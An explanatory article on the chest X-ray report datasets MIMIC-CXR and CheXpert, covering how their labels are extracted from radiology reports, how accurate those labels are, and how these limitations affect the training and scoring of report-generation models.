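# Label and demographic limitations of chest X-ray report datasets such as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR

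## What are CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and how do report generators use them?

MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are two large public collections of chest X-ray images. MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and pairs its images with the reports that radiologists wrote about them. CheXpert comes from Stanford Hospital in California. Stanford published it in 2019 with labels for 14 categories but without the reports, and added the reports in 2024 under the name CheXpert Plus. Researchers use both collections to build and test report generators, which are models that write a radiology report from an image. They remain the standard choice. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking*, an October 2026 comparison of report generators, tests them on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus and a small Indiana collection called IU X-ray. Much of the evidence on how well these models work, and for which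 patients, therefore comes from X-rays taken at two American teaching hospitals between 2002 and 2017.

### The image and its report

A chest radiograph is an image made by passing X-rays through the chest onto a detector. Air-filled lung lets most of the X-rays through and appears dark, while bone, fluid and metal block more of them and appear light. Doctors order chest radiographs to look for heart and lung disease, or to check that a pacemaker, catheter or tube is in the right place.

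The view of a chest X-ray is the direction in which the beam passes through the body. In a PA view the X-rays travel from back to front, and the patient usually stands. In an AP view they travel from front to back, often from a portable machine at the bedside because the patient is too ill to stand. A lateral view is taken from the side. The view is therefore a rough clue to how sick the patient is, and it also affects the image, since the heart looks larger in an AP view. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) reports that 66% of the dataset's images come from examinations with a PA and a lateral view and 33% from portable AP examinations. A PA-and-lateral examination normally yields at least two images and a portable one often yields only one, so portable examinations probably make up well over a third of all examinations.

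One examination of one patient is a study, with one or more images and one report. An invented report might read:

> **Indication:** 71-year-old woman with cough and fever.
> **Comparison:** Radiograph from two days earlier.
> **Findings:** Small left pleural effusion, slightly larger than before. Opacity at the left base. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal. Pacemaker in unchanged position.
> **Impression:** Small left pleural effusion, slightly larger. Possible pneumonia at the left base.

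The indication is the reason for the examination, and the comparison lists the earlier studies that the radiologist consulted. The findings describe what the image shows. This report notes a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and an opacity (a light patch), but no pneumothorax (air outside the lung). The impression is the short conclusion for the doctor who ordered the study. Here it leaves out the pacemaker and the normal heart mentioned earlier in the report.

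In practice, reports do not all have the same sections. Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*, sorted the Stanford reports into as many as 11 sections because the radiologists did not use section names consistently. Nearly all of the 187,711 reports have an impression, but only 47,328, about a quarter, have a findings section. The impressions total 13.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 8.0 million in MIMIC-CXR, which has some 40,000 more reports. In MIMIC-CXR, 83% of reports have an impression, according to Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, which describes a companion release with smaller image files and labels. A developer who wants a model to write findings can use only about a quarter of the Stanford reports, so "trained on CheXpert Plus" can mean quite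 different amounts of text.

### Where the images come from

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains studies from Stanford Hospital's inpatient and outpatient centres. CheXpert Plus has the same images, except those from 186 studies whose reports Stanford could not recover, and adds patient details such as age, sex, race and insurance. The newest large collection is *ReXGradient-160K*, from 79 sites. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) obtained it from Gradient Health, a medical data supplier, and used GPT-4o to divide every report into the same four sections.

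| Dataset | Institution | Years | Images | Studies | Patients | Patient source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 227,835 | 65,379 | People with at least one emergency-department chest X-ray; all their chest X-rays in those years |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 187,641 (training set) | 65,240 | Inpatient and outpatient centres |
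| CheXpert Plus | Stanford Hospital | 2002–2017 | 223,228 | 187,711 | 64,725 | As CheXpert |
| IU X-ray | Indiana Network for Patient Care | Not given | 7,470 (8,121 collected) | 3,955 (3,996 collected) | 3,996 collected | Hospitals in the network |
| ReXGradient-160K | 79 sites in 3 US health systems | Not given | 273,004 | 160,000 | 109,487 | Care setting not given |

Papers report different values for several of these numbers. For IU X-ray, some give the collected counts and others the final counts, and the review *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)* gives both. *ReXVQA* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions made from ReXGradient reports, lists ReXGradient at 170,000 studies from four health systems. The extra 10,000 studies are a private test set, which probably also explains the extra health system.

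Everyone in MIMIC-CXR had at least one chest X-ray in the emergency department, but an image may come from another day and another ward. Some papers call it intensive-care data, and others describe emergency patients. Johnson and colleagues searched the hospital's records for chest radiographs from the emergency department to identify patients. They then collected every chest radiograph and report that the hospital held for those patients from 2011 to 2016, whichever department had ordered it. Some images have the letters "MICU", for medical intensive care unit, in the picture. The dataset excludes patients who only ever came for planned outpatient X-rays.

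The intensive-care description probably comes from the dataset's name. MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, and *CXR-LLaVA*, a paper on a report generator, introduces the dataset that way. Unlike MIMIC-CXR, the intensive-care collection in *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* consists entirely of bedside AP views, with 215,381 images from 47,724 intensive-care patients in Aachen, Germany.

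Researchers use two other collections mainly to train and compare image classifiers. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, contains 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients. *PadChest* (Bustos, 2019) describes a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 images of 67,000 patients.

### Training text, reference and score

A generator meets these data in three roles.

Developers train report generators on radiologists' reports. They give the model an image, sometimes with the indication and an earlier study, and adjust it to assign a higher probability to each next word of the report. Many developers stop there. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a second stage in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*. Their model, UniRG-CXR, writes whole reports, a program scores them against the radiologist's, and the developers adjust the model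 to raise the score. They added this stage because a model trained only to predict words tends to pick up the stock phrases of its training hospital.

At test time, the radiologist's report serves as the reference report. The simplest way to compare a generated report with it is a word-overlap score such as BLEU or ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases. This scoring doesn't use the image, and the reference omits any finding that the radiologist missed or thought not worth mentioning. Human graders can avoid this problem by looking at the X-rays. Liu and colleagues had four radiologists rate generated reports this way, but the process is slow, so benchmarks with thousands of studies use the reference report instead.

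Researchers use labels to score generated reports. A labeller, a program that turns report text into marks for a fixed list of conditions, processes the generated report and the reference report, and a script compares the two sets of marks. Each CheXpert label is positive, negative, uncertain, or blank if the report does not mention the condition. Most scoring scripts need a yes or no for each condition. *REVA-PO* (2026), a recent generator paper, follows a common rule that turns positive into 1 and the other three marks into 0. Under that rule, the "possible pneumonia" in the invented report counts as no pneumonia, so a generator that wrote "pneumonia at the left base" would be given a false positive, while one that left pneumonia out would be scored as correct.

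Irvin and colleagues made the labels to train image classifiers, which give a probability for each of the 14 categories instead of writing text. A classifier learns to predict the labels, so wrong labels make the model itself worse, whereas for a generator they mostly make its score less reliable. This difference matters because most fairness research on these datasets has studied classifiers.

Radiologists write reports on patients' images, and these reports serve both as training text for the generator and as references for testing it. A labeller then extracts conditions from the generated and reference reports to produce a label score. If the patient mix is skewed, the generator gets less practice on the smaller group, that group's reports weigh less in an average score, and its label score for a rare condition may depend on a handful of cases. When training reports omit something visible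 in the image, the generator learns to omit it too. When a reference report omits it, a generator that describes it loses points, and the label score counts the correct statement as a false alarm because the condition is blank in the reference's labels. Labelling errors leave the training text and word-overlap scores unchanged, but they can distort the label score through either report, since the labeller is applied to both. They can also affect training if label-based scores are used as a reward. UniRG-CXR does this in part, since one component of its reward is SembScore, which relies on a labeller called CheXbert.

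### Sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and F1

Label scores are calculated from four counts. Suppose a generator writes reports for 1,000 studies, and the labeller finds pleural effusion in 100 of the reference reports.

| | Effusion in reference report | No effusion in reference report |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion in generated report | 80 | 40 |
| No effusion in generated report | 20 | 860 |

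Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the generator detects: 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears: 860 of 900, or 95.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of its positive statements that are correct: 80 of 120, or 67%. Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". F1 is the harmonic mean of those two:

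F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value) = 0.73

"True" here means only that the labeller found the condition in the radiologist's text, so the patient may not have it.

F1 does not count the 860 correctly cleared studies, and it depends on how common the condition is. If only 20 of another 1,000 patients have an effusion, a generator with the same sensitivity and specificity finds 16 cases, misses 4 and raises about 44 false alarms. Positive predictive value drops to 27% and F1 to 0.40. The gap in F1 between the two groups is 0.33, even though sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

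Each of the 14 categories has its own F1 score. A macro-average weights these scores equally, so fractures, which are rare in these datasets, count as much as effusions. A micro-average pools the counts from all categories before computing F1, so the common categories dominate.

### ReXrank and the generators of 2026

For years, each paper on report generation chose its own data split and scores, which made results hard to compare. ReXrank, a public leaderboard from a group at Harvard Medical School, runs all models on the same four test sets. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) lists them: the private ReXGradient set of 10,000 studies from 67 US sites, 2,347 studies from the official MIMIC-CXR test split, 590 from IU X-ray and 200 from CheXpert Plus. Stanford never defined an official test split for CheXpert Plus (*RadEval*, 2025),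 so ReXrank uses the validation set. Only 62 of those 200 studies have a findings section to compare generated reports with. The leaderboard's default score is RadCliQ, a composite of several measures that agrees with radiologists' judgement better than the individual measures do.

In February 2026, Microsoft Research's UniRG-CXR ranked first overall on the leaderboard, overtaking models including MedVersa, Microsoft's earlier MAIRA-2 and Google's MedGemma. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared those three with Lingshu and AIRead-CXR. *RadMatch* (2026), an evaluation from September, also covers CheXagent-2, CheXOne and the newer MedGemma 1.5. The developers' *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts reports from images, earlier studies and clinical context.

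Report generators' scores depend heavily on the share of normal studies in the test set. In a ReXrank competition that closed in March 2025, MAIRA-2 wrote reports without a significant error for 92% of normal studies, while the best model on abnormal studies, MedVersa, did so for only 43%. Models have advanced since then, but normal studies still influence the results. On IU X-ray, *RadMatch* found no model statistically better than a template report. It describes the set as mostly normal, although Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues, in *Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval*, had earlier marked 2,314 of the 3,955 Indiana reports as abnormal. Their scheme also covered long-standing bone changes that few doctors would act on, such as spurs on the spine, which may partly explain the difference.

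A high rank on ReXrank is also weaker evidence than it used to be that a model will work at new hospitals. While ReXGradient was entirely private, it was an external test for models trained on data from Boston or Stanford. Since May 2025, anyone who accepts the licence can train on 140,000 studies from the same supplier. Liu and colleagues trained UniRG-CXR on these studies and on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus and IU X-ray, so none of the four leaderboard sets is an external test for it. Its biggest leads, more than 50% over the previous best score, are on ReXGradient and IU X-ray. To check its performance on outside data, they trained a version without IU X-ray and tested it on that dataset and on a private collection that had supplied no training data. This version still scored higher than the other models on both.

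## How are the labels made from reports, and how often are they wrong?

The labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR come from programs that search radiologists' reports for words and phrases. No radiologist checked the labels on the training images one by one. The programs find nearly every mention of most conditions, but they handle "no" and "possible" less well. For a rare condition, misreading even a small share of negations can make a large share of the positive labels wrong. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of the images in 2025, they agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels.

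### The CheXpert labeller, step by step

Irvin and colleagues wrote the CheXpert labeller for the Stanford reports. It follows fixed rules and does not learn from examples. Suppose the impression of a report consists of a single sentence, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." (Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air.)

The labeller first looks for mentions by searching the impression for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled for each category. Here it finds "consolidation" and "pneumonia".

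Next, the labeller classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It works out which words in the sentence depend on which, then tries three groups of rules in order: some uncertainty rules, the negation rules, and the remaining uncertainty rules. In "cannot exclude pneumothorax", the word "exclude" would trigger a negation rule if the rule for "cannot exclude" did not come first. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. In the example, "consolidation" is negative because "no" attaches directly to it. "Pneumonia" is also negated, but it comes later, after "to suggest", so the labeller marks it negative only if a rule covers that construction.

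Finally, the labeler combines the mentions of each category into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive. Otherwise, it is uncertain if any mention is uncertain, and negative if all its mentions are negative. A category with no mentions is left blank. "No Finding" is positive if none of the 12 conditions is positive or uncertain.

The example should be labeled negative for Consolidation and Pneumonia, and positive for No Finding. But *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) prints two MIMIC-CXR reports with almost the same wording in the impression, and both are labeled positive for pneumonia. Probably no negation rule reached the word "pneumonia", so the default applied. Under the rule for No Finding, the same mistake also removes the No Finding label from a normal report, which then has two wrong labels.

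For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues labelled each report from its impression section, from the findings if there was no impression, or from the last section if there was neither. They ran two programs: the CheXpert labeller and NegBio, an older rule-based tool used to label ChestX-ray14. The two disagreed on fewer than 3% of reports in every category. This agreement is limited evidence of accuracy because Johnson and colleagues gave NegBio the CheXpert phrase list, so both programs miss the same unusual wordings and can differ only in how they classify a mention. The largest difference is for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), which NegBio marked as uncertain in 11,899 reports and CheXpert in 6,235 (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Image Labels On-the-Fly for Training Robust Classification Models*).

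Which section of a report is labelled may matter more than which program labels it. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists separately labelled the findings and impression sections of the reports for 735 MIMIC-CXR images. Across four common conditions, labels from the two sections of the same report had an average Cohen's kappa of only 0.31, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Radiologists assigned both sets of labels, so this disagreement is not a labelling error in the usual sense. But the released MIMIC-CXR labels come mostly from impressions, which makes them a poor reference for a generator that writes findings. A scoring script can avoid this problem by labelling the reference findings afresh.

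### What to do with "possible"

Uncertain labels are common, and for some findings they outnumber positive ones. In the CheXpert training set, 15,658 studies have an uncertain label for pneumonia and 4,576 have a positive one. For consolidation, there are almost twice as many uncertain labels as positive ones. In MIMIC-CXR, 17,789 reports have an uncertain label for pneumonia and 15,769 have a positive one.

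Irvin and colleagues trained image classifiers using five ways of handling uncertain labels: leaving them out of training, counting them as negative, counting them as positive, replacing them with an earlier model's predictions, and treating "uncertain" as a third class. They tested the classifiers on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

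| Policy for uncertain labels | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Count as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Count as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Replace with a model's prediction | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

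No policy is best for every condition. Counting "possible" as "yes" helps for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) but hurts for consolidation, possibly because "possible atelectasis" usually turns out to be atelectasis, while "possible consolidation" is more often something else. With 200 studies, the confidence intervals overlap, so even these differences could partly be due to chance.

The policy for uncertain labels also affects label accuracy. Wang and colleagues had a staff member, trained by a radiologist, label 1,000 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand, and compared the automatic labels with these. The CheXpert labels had an average AUROC of 0.868 with uncertain counted as positive and 0.809 with uncertain counted as negative. The corresponding NegBio figures were 0.869 and 0.805. For a yes-or-no label, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The two labellers were almost equally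 accurate, but counting uncertain labels as positive rather than negative raised the average AUROC by about 0.06.

How uncertain labels are counted affects the scores of report generators. The common rule, which counts only positive labels as 1, treats 77% of the Stanford studies whose reports mention definite or possible pneumonia as not having it.

### The original tests on hand-labelled reports

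Irvin and colleagues tested their labeller on 1,000 Stanford reports, each from a different patient. Two radiologists labelled the reports and settled disagreements by discussion. Johnson and colleagues did a similar test on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, selected to include enough cases of each condition. Both teams tested how well the labeller finds mentions and recognises negation and uncertainty. The table gives the F1 scores, with Stanford first and MIMIC-CXR second.

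| Condition | Finding a mention | Recognising negation | Recognising uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.47 |
| Pleural effusion | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.51 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.76 / 0.17 |
| Consolidation | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.21 |
| Edema | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.21 |
| Atelectasis | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.43 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
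| Cardiomegaly | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.73 / none of 14 found |

The labeller did worse on MIMIC-CXR's Boston reports than on Stanford's by almost every measure, and much worse at identifying uncertainty. This is probably partly because it was written for Stanford's reports. Some of the MIMIC-CXR figures are also based on very few cases, such as eight uncertain mentions of pneumothorax and four negated mentions of atelectasis.

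On the Stanford reports, the labeller is worse at detecting negation for pneumonia than for any other common condition, which is consistent with the example sentence. In the MIMIC-CXR sample, 83 reports ruled out pneumonia, and the labeller correctly marked 59 of them as negative. It rarely misses a mention of pneumonia, so it must have marked most of the other 24 as positive or uncertain.

The No Finding label was also often wrong. The labeller gave it to about 68 of the 687 reports, and the radiologist agreed with 26. The sample contained few normal reports, so the share of correct labels should be higher in the full dataset, where a third of reports have the label. But the rule itself causes some errors. If a report describes only an abnormality outside the 12 conditions, the labeller leaves every condition blank and marks the report as No Finding.

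Neither team published the share of positive labels that are correct, which would be the most useful figure. High scores for finding mentions do not measure it, because "no pneumothorax" also counts as a mention of pneumothorax.

### CheXbert and the language-model labellers

In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules with a trained model. They started from a version of BERT already trained on medical writing. BERT is a language model that represents each word in the context of the whole text. They trained it to reproduce the CheXpert labeller's output on Stanford reports, then corrected it by training it further on the 1,000 hand-labelled reports. To get more examples, they translated the hand-labelled reports into German and back, which gave the same content in different words.

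On the 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert reached an average F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the CheXpert labeller. One radiologist's labels, scored against another's, reached 0.805. F1 improved most for pneumonia, rising by 0.15 to 0.835, followed by fracture and consolidation. It did not improve for Lung Lesion or Lung Opacity. In examples from Smit and colleagues, the CheXpert labeller marks fracture as positive in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" and misses "cariomegaly" because of the spelling. A model trained only on the rule-based labels got both right, so it had learned something more general than the rules.

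Since 2024, researchers have mostly turned to large language models, which can label a report from a written instruction. Running a large model on hundreds of thousands of reports is expensive, so some groups use one to label a sample and then train a small model on those labels. CheX-GPT (2024) is an early example, and *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) extends the approach from 13 to 76 kinds of abnormality to score generated reports. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations* (2024) introduces MAPLEZ, whose macro-averaged F1 is 3.6 points above that of competing labellers. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) describes a compact labeller that also returns the text supporting each label, so that a person can check the label.

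How much newer labellers improve on CheXbert depends on which labels are counted. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (Abdullah and Kim, 2025) describes a small language model that scored 0.901 on the same 687 reports Smit and colleagues had used, compared with 0.905 for CheXbert and 0.886 for the rule-based CheXpert labeller. These scores show no improvement since 2020 and only a small gap between CheXbert and the older rules. Smit and colleagues had found a wider gap, with CheXbert at 0.80 and the CheXpert labeller at 0.74. Abdullah and Kim's average probably includes blank labels, which are easy to get right. For Pleural Other, a category that few reports mention, CheXbert scored 0.53 in Smit and colleagues' paper and 0.96 in Abdullah and Kim's.

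*CLEAR* (2025) found the same pattern within one experiment. Its language-model labeller beat the older ones by 15.8% on positive labels but only 4.1% on all labels.

The files that researchers download still contain labels from the older labellers. MIMIC-CXR-JPG has CheXpert and NegBio labels, and the training images in the original CheXpert release have labels from the CheXpert labeller. In a July 2026 comparison of public datasets, Fytas and colleagues still list automatic extraction from reports as the source of the labels for both. Some groups have made their own labels. *ChexFract* (2025) reports that the CheXpert labeller missed many fractures that radiologists had clearly described in the MIMIC-CXR test set, and its developers relabelled the set with GPT-4o. In *Med-AR*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build more detailed label sets for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert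 from the reports. It is also difficult to check a new labeller on the 687 hand-labelled reports, because, as Fytas and colleagues point out, those labels belong to an earlier version of MIMIC-CXR and the text does not always match the current reports.

### The 2025 audit

Rafferty and Rajan asked two board-certified radiologists to check the labels against the images. They drew 120 images from each dataset, 20 for each of six labels. Each radiologist said whether they agreed with each image's label and, if not, proposed another. The table gives the share of labels each radiologist agreed with.

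| Label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 1 | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 2 | CheXpert, radiologist 1 | CheXpert, radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| "Lung Cancer" | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All six | 52% | 59% | 49% | 50% |

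A radiologist can disagree with a label because the program misread the report, or because the report and the image are hard to reconcile. To separate the two causes, Rafferty and Rajan checked the report for every image where at least one radiologist had disagreed with the label. Of the 70 such images in CheXpert, the report supported the radiologist in 64 cases, the label in 5 and neither in 1. In MIMIC-CXR, it supported the radiologist in 61 cases, the label in 8 and neither in 5. Most of the disputed labels therefore contradicted the reports they came from, often because the program had missed a negation.

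This is the most direct evidence available on wrong positive labels, but the samples are small. Each percentage in the table comes from 20 images, so a figure of 45% is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 68%. The two radiologists also disagreed on about a fifth of the images. In most of these cases, one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the condition.

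The "Lung Cancer" row can count correct labels as errors. The original label is Lung Lesion, which covers nodules and masses of all kinds, but Rafferty and Rajan renamed it on a radiologist's advice. A benign nodule correctly labelled Lung Lesion is therefore wrong under the new name. Without this row, agreement rises to 59% and 65% for the two radiologists in MIMIC-CXR and to 52% for both in CheXpert.

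The overall figures also give each label equal weight, although No Finding is far more common than pneumothorax. Rafferty and Rajan list how many images of each class they used in the rest of their paper. Weighting the labels by those counts gives 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR, and 55% and 57% for CheXpert. So the overall figure depends heavily on the sampling for MIMIC-CXR, and less so for CheXpert.

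Some of the paper's counts are wrong. It gives the number of disputed MIMIC-CXR images as 71, but 61, 8 and 5 add up to 74. The other MIMIC-CXR counts are also inconsistent. If the radiologists rejected 58 and 49 labels and split on 24 images, then both rejected 41.5 labels, which is not a whole number. These errors are too small to change the result, since the report supported the radiologist in 82% of cases if the total is 74 and 86% if it is 71. One of the printed examples has a report labeled for both pneumonia and lung cancer, although its whole impression is "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." The procedure of Johnson and colleagues uses only the impression when there is one, so it could not have found a lung lesion there. The lung cancer label may have come from other text, such as the lymphoma described in the findings.

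### How 90% accuracy and 50% agreement can both be right

Tests of labellers on report text tend to give results around 90%. The audit's results differ mostly because it measures something different, so the gap need not mean that either is badly wrong.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports truly describe pneumonia. The labeller catches 45 of them, and wrongly marks another 76 reports as positive.

| | Pneumonia in report | No pneumonia in report |
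|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 45 | 76 |
| Not labelled positive | 5 | 874 |

The labeller is right about 919 of the 1,000 reports (45 positive and 874 negative), so its accuracy is 92%. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 92%. But only 45 of the 121 reports it marked as positive, or 37%, are correct. Accuracy is high mainly because 874 of the correct labels are negative. If 500 of the 1,000 reports described pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 92% of the positive labels correct.

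The audit sampled images by label, so for five of its six classes it measured something close to the 37%, while the tests on report text mostly measured something closer to the 92%.

In the 687 reports, the CheXpert labeller failed to recognise about 9% of the negated pneumothoraces, and its F1 score for negation was 0.92. Even this error rate could produce many false positive labels, because radiologists often rule out pneumothorax. In MIMIC-CXR, 42,335 reports have a negative label for it and only 9,317 have a positive one. If the 9% held across the dataset, the labeller would have missed roughly 4,000 negations. Only 868 reports are labelled uncertain, so a few thousand of the 9,317 positive labels could be false. The true number may well be lower, because the 687 reports were not a random sample.

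This still doesn't fully explain why the radiologists accepted only 30% to 40% of the pneumothorax labels in MIMIC-CXR. Some of the gap arises because they checked the labels against the images, while the labels were made from the text of the reports. In another of Rafferty and Rajan's examples, the report describes a small effusion and the label correctly records it, but one of the two radiologists saw nothing abnormal in the image. The small sample also accounts for some of the gap.

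A similar check of chest CT labels suggests that the newer labellers would remove many of these errors. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, compared the released labels of a large public CT dataset with labels from GPT-5.4. The two sets agreed on 96.4% of about 440,000 labels and disagreed on about 16,000. Radiologists reviewed 97 of these disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72.

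These results suggest that a blank or negative label usually matches the report, but a positive label for pneumonia or pneumothorax may be correct only slightly more than half the time.

### Do better labels make better image models?

In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) tested whether more accurate labels produce better classifiers. They labelled the CheXpert training set with different labellers, trained the same kind of classifier on each version, and tested the classifiers on 500 studies that radiologists had labelled from the images.

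CheXbert's advantage disappeared when uncertain labels were counted as negative, with the classifiers trained on CheXpert and CheXbert labels both reaching a weighted average AUROC of 0.83. When uncertain labels were counted as positive, the AUROCs fell to 0.76 for CheXpert and 0.79 for CheXbert. The policy for uncertain labels again mattered more than the choice of labeller. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the space around it), switching from negative to positive lowered the AUROC of the classifier trained on CheXpert labels from 0.69 to 0.30, well below chance.

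The likely reason is that CheXbert is better at extracting what the report states, but extraction errors account for only some of the disagreement between labels and images. Against the radiologists' image readings, the labels from both programs had the same weighted F1, 0.50 with uncertain counted as negative and 0.55 with uncertain counted as positive. Only VisualCheXbert, a labeller trained to predict what the image shows, gave a better classifier, with an AUROC of 0.87.

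Later results mostly suggest that changing the labels brings small gains. Training on MAPLEZ labels raised classifiers' AUROC by 1.1 points. On CT scans, *More performant and scalable* (2025) found that models trained on language-model labels did about as well as models trained on the official ones, while *GreenRFM* (2026) reports an increase from 0.858 to 0.874. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) found that how uncertain labels were treated made no significant difference for X-rays of the arm. Wang and colleagues improved a classifier by combining the old labels. It learned during training how much weight to give each labeller and each uncertainty policy, and its average AUROC on hand-labelled Indiana images rose from 0.751 to 0.794.

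Classifiers tolerate considerable label noise in training. Errors in the test labels are a more serious problem because they can hide an improvement. Rafferty and Rajan note that a model tested against flawed labels may be scored higher for reproducing their mistakes, and that a model that correctly rules out pneumonia is marked wrong if the labeller missed the "no" in the report.

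## Does a report record everything the image shows?

Radiologists leave out findings they consider unimportant and include some that nobody could see in the current image alone. Even a perfect labeller recovers only what the radiologist wrote. On 500 Stanford X-ray studies, a radiologist's labels from the reports agreed only modestly with a panel's labels from the images. The reports' impressions omitted two-thirds of the enlarged hearts that the panel saw. A model trained to generate such reports can learn to leave findings out too.

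Rafferty and Rajan's 2025 audit traced most disputed labels to misread reports, but it could hardly have detected findings that radiologists left out of their reports. They mainly checked positive labels, and an omitted finding has a blank label.

### The VisualCheXbert comparison

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for the 500 studies in the CheXpert test set. For the first, five radiologists looked at each image without the report or the patient's history and marked each of 14 categories as positive or negative, and the majority vote became the label. For the second, a radiologist who did not see the images labelled the impression section of each report. Because radiologists assigned both sets, errors by an automated labeller cannot explain the differences between them.

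They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sets of labels would match if the positive labels in each set were assigned at random, with their number unchanged. The counts for No Finding show why correcting for it matters.

| | No Finding in report | Not No Finding in report |
|---|---|---|
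| No Finding on image | 24 | 38 |
| Not No Finding on image | 40 | 398 |

The report labels and the panel's labels agree on whether a study is normal in 422 of 500 studies, or 84%. But only about an eighth of the studies are labeled normal in each set, so labels assigned at random at that rate would agree on 78%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.844 − 0.780) ÷ (1 − 0.780), or 0.29. The panel considered 62 studies normal, and the report labels matched on only 24 of them.

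The next table covers the eight categories with at least 50 positive images. Blank report labels count as negative. The lower kappa comes from counting every uncertain report label as a disagreement, and the higher one from counting them all as agreements.

| Category | Positive on image | Positive on image, negative in report | Negative on image, positive in report | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
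| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 253 | 223 | 5 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 75 | 31 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 101 | 15 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| No Finding | 62 | 38 | 40 | 0.29 |
| Edema | 78 | 26 | 49 | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Lung Opacity | 264 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Pleural Effusion | 104 | 11 | 65 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Support Devices | 261 | 53 | 13 | 0.74 |

Average kappa is between 0.31 and 0.43. The impressions omit most of the enlarged hearts but include 65 pleural effusions that the panel did not see.

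### Why the labels disagree

Jain and colleagues asked a radiologist to review the disagreements using both the image and the full report. Some causes of disagreement came from how they set up the comparison, while others would affect any generator trained on these reports.

One cause is the label hierarchy, because the instructions for labelling reports were to mark only the most specific condition. Lung Opacity is the parent category of Edema, so a report of edema got a positive label for Edema and a blank one for Lung Opacity, while the image panel marked each category separately. This rule can account for less than a third of the 223 missing labels for Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, the parent of Cardiomegaly, although Jain and colleagues suggest it as the explanation. By their own counts, at most 65 impressions can have had a positive label for Cardiomegaly (50 where the panel agreed and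 15 where it did not). Most of the other impressions probably did not mention the size of the heart. Without the two parent categories, average kappa rises only to between 0.36 and 0.49. The rule comes from the study's instructions and does not affect a generator's training text.

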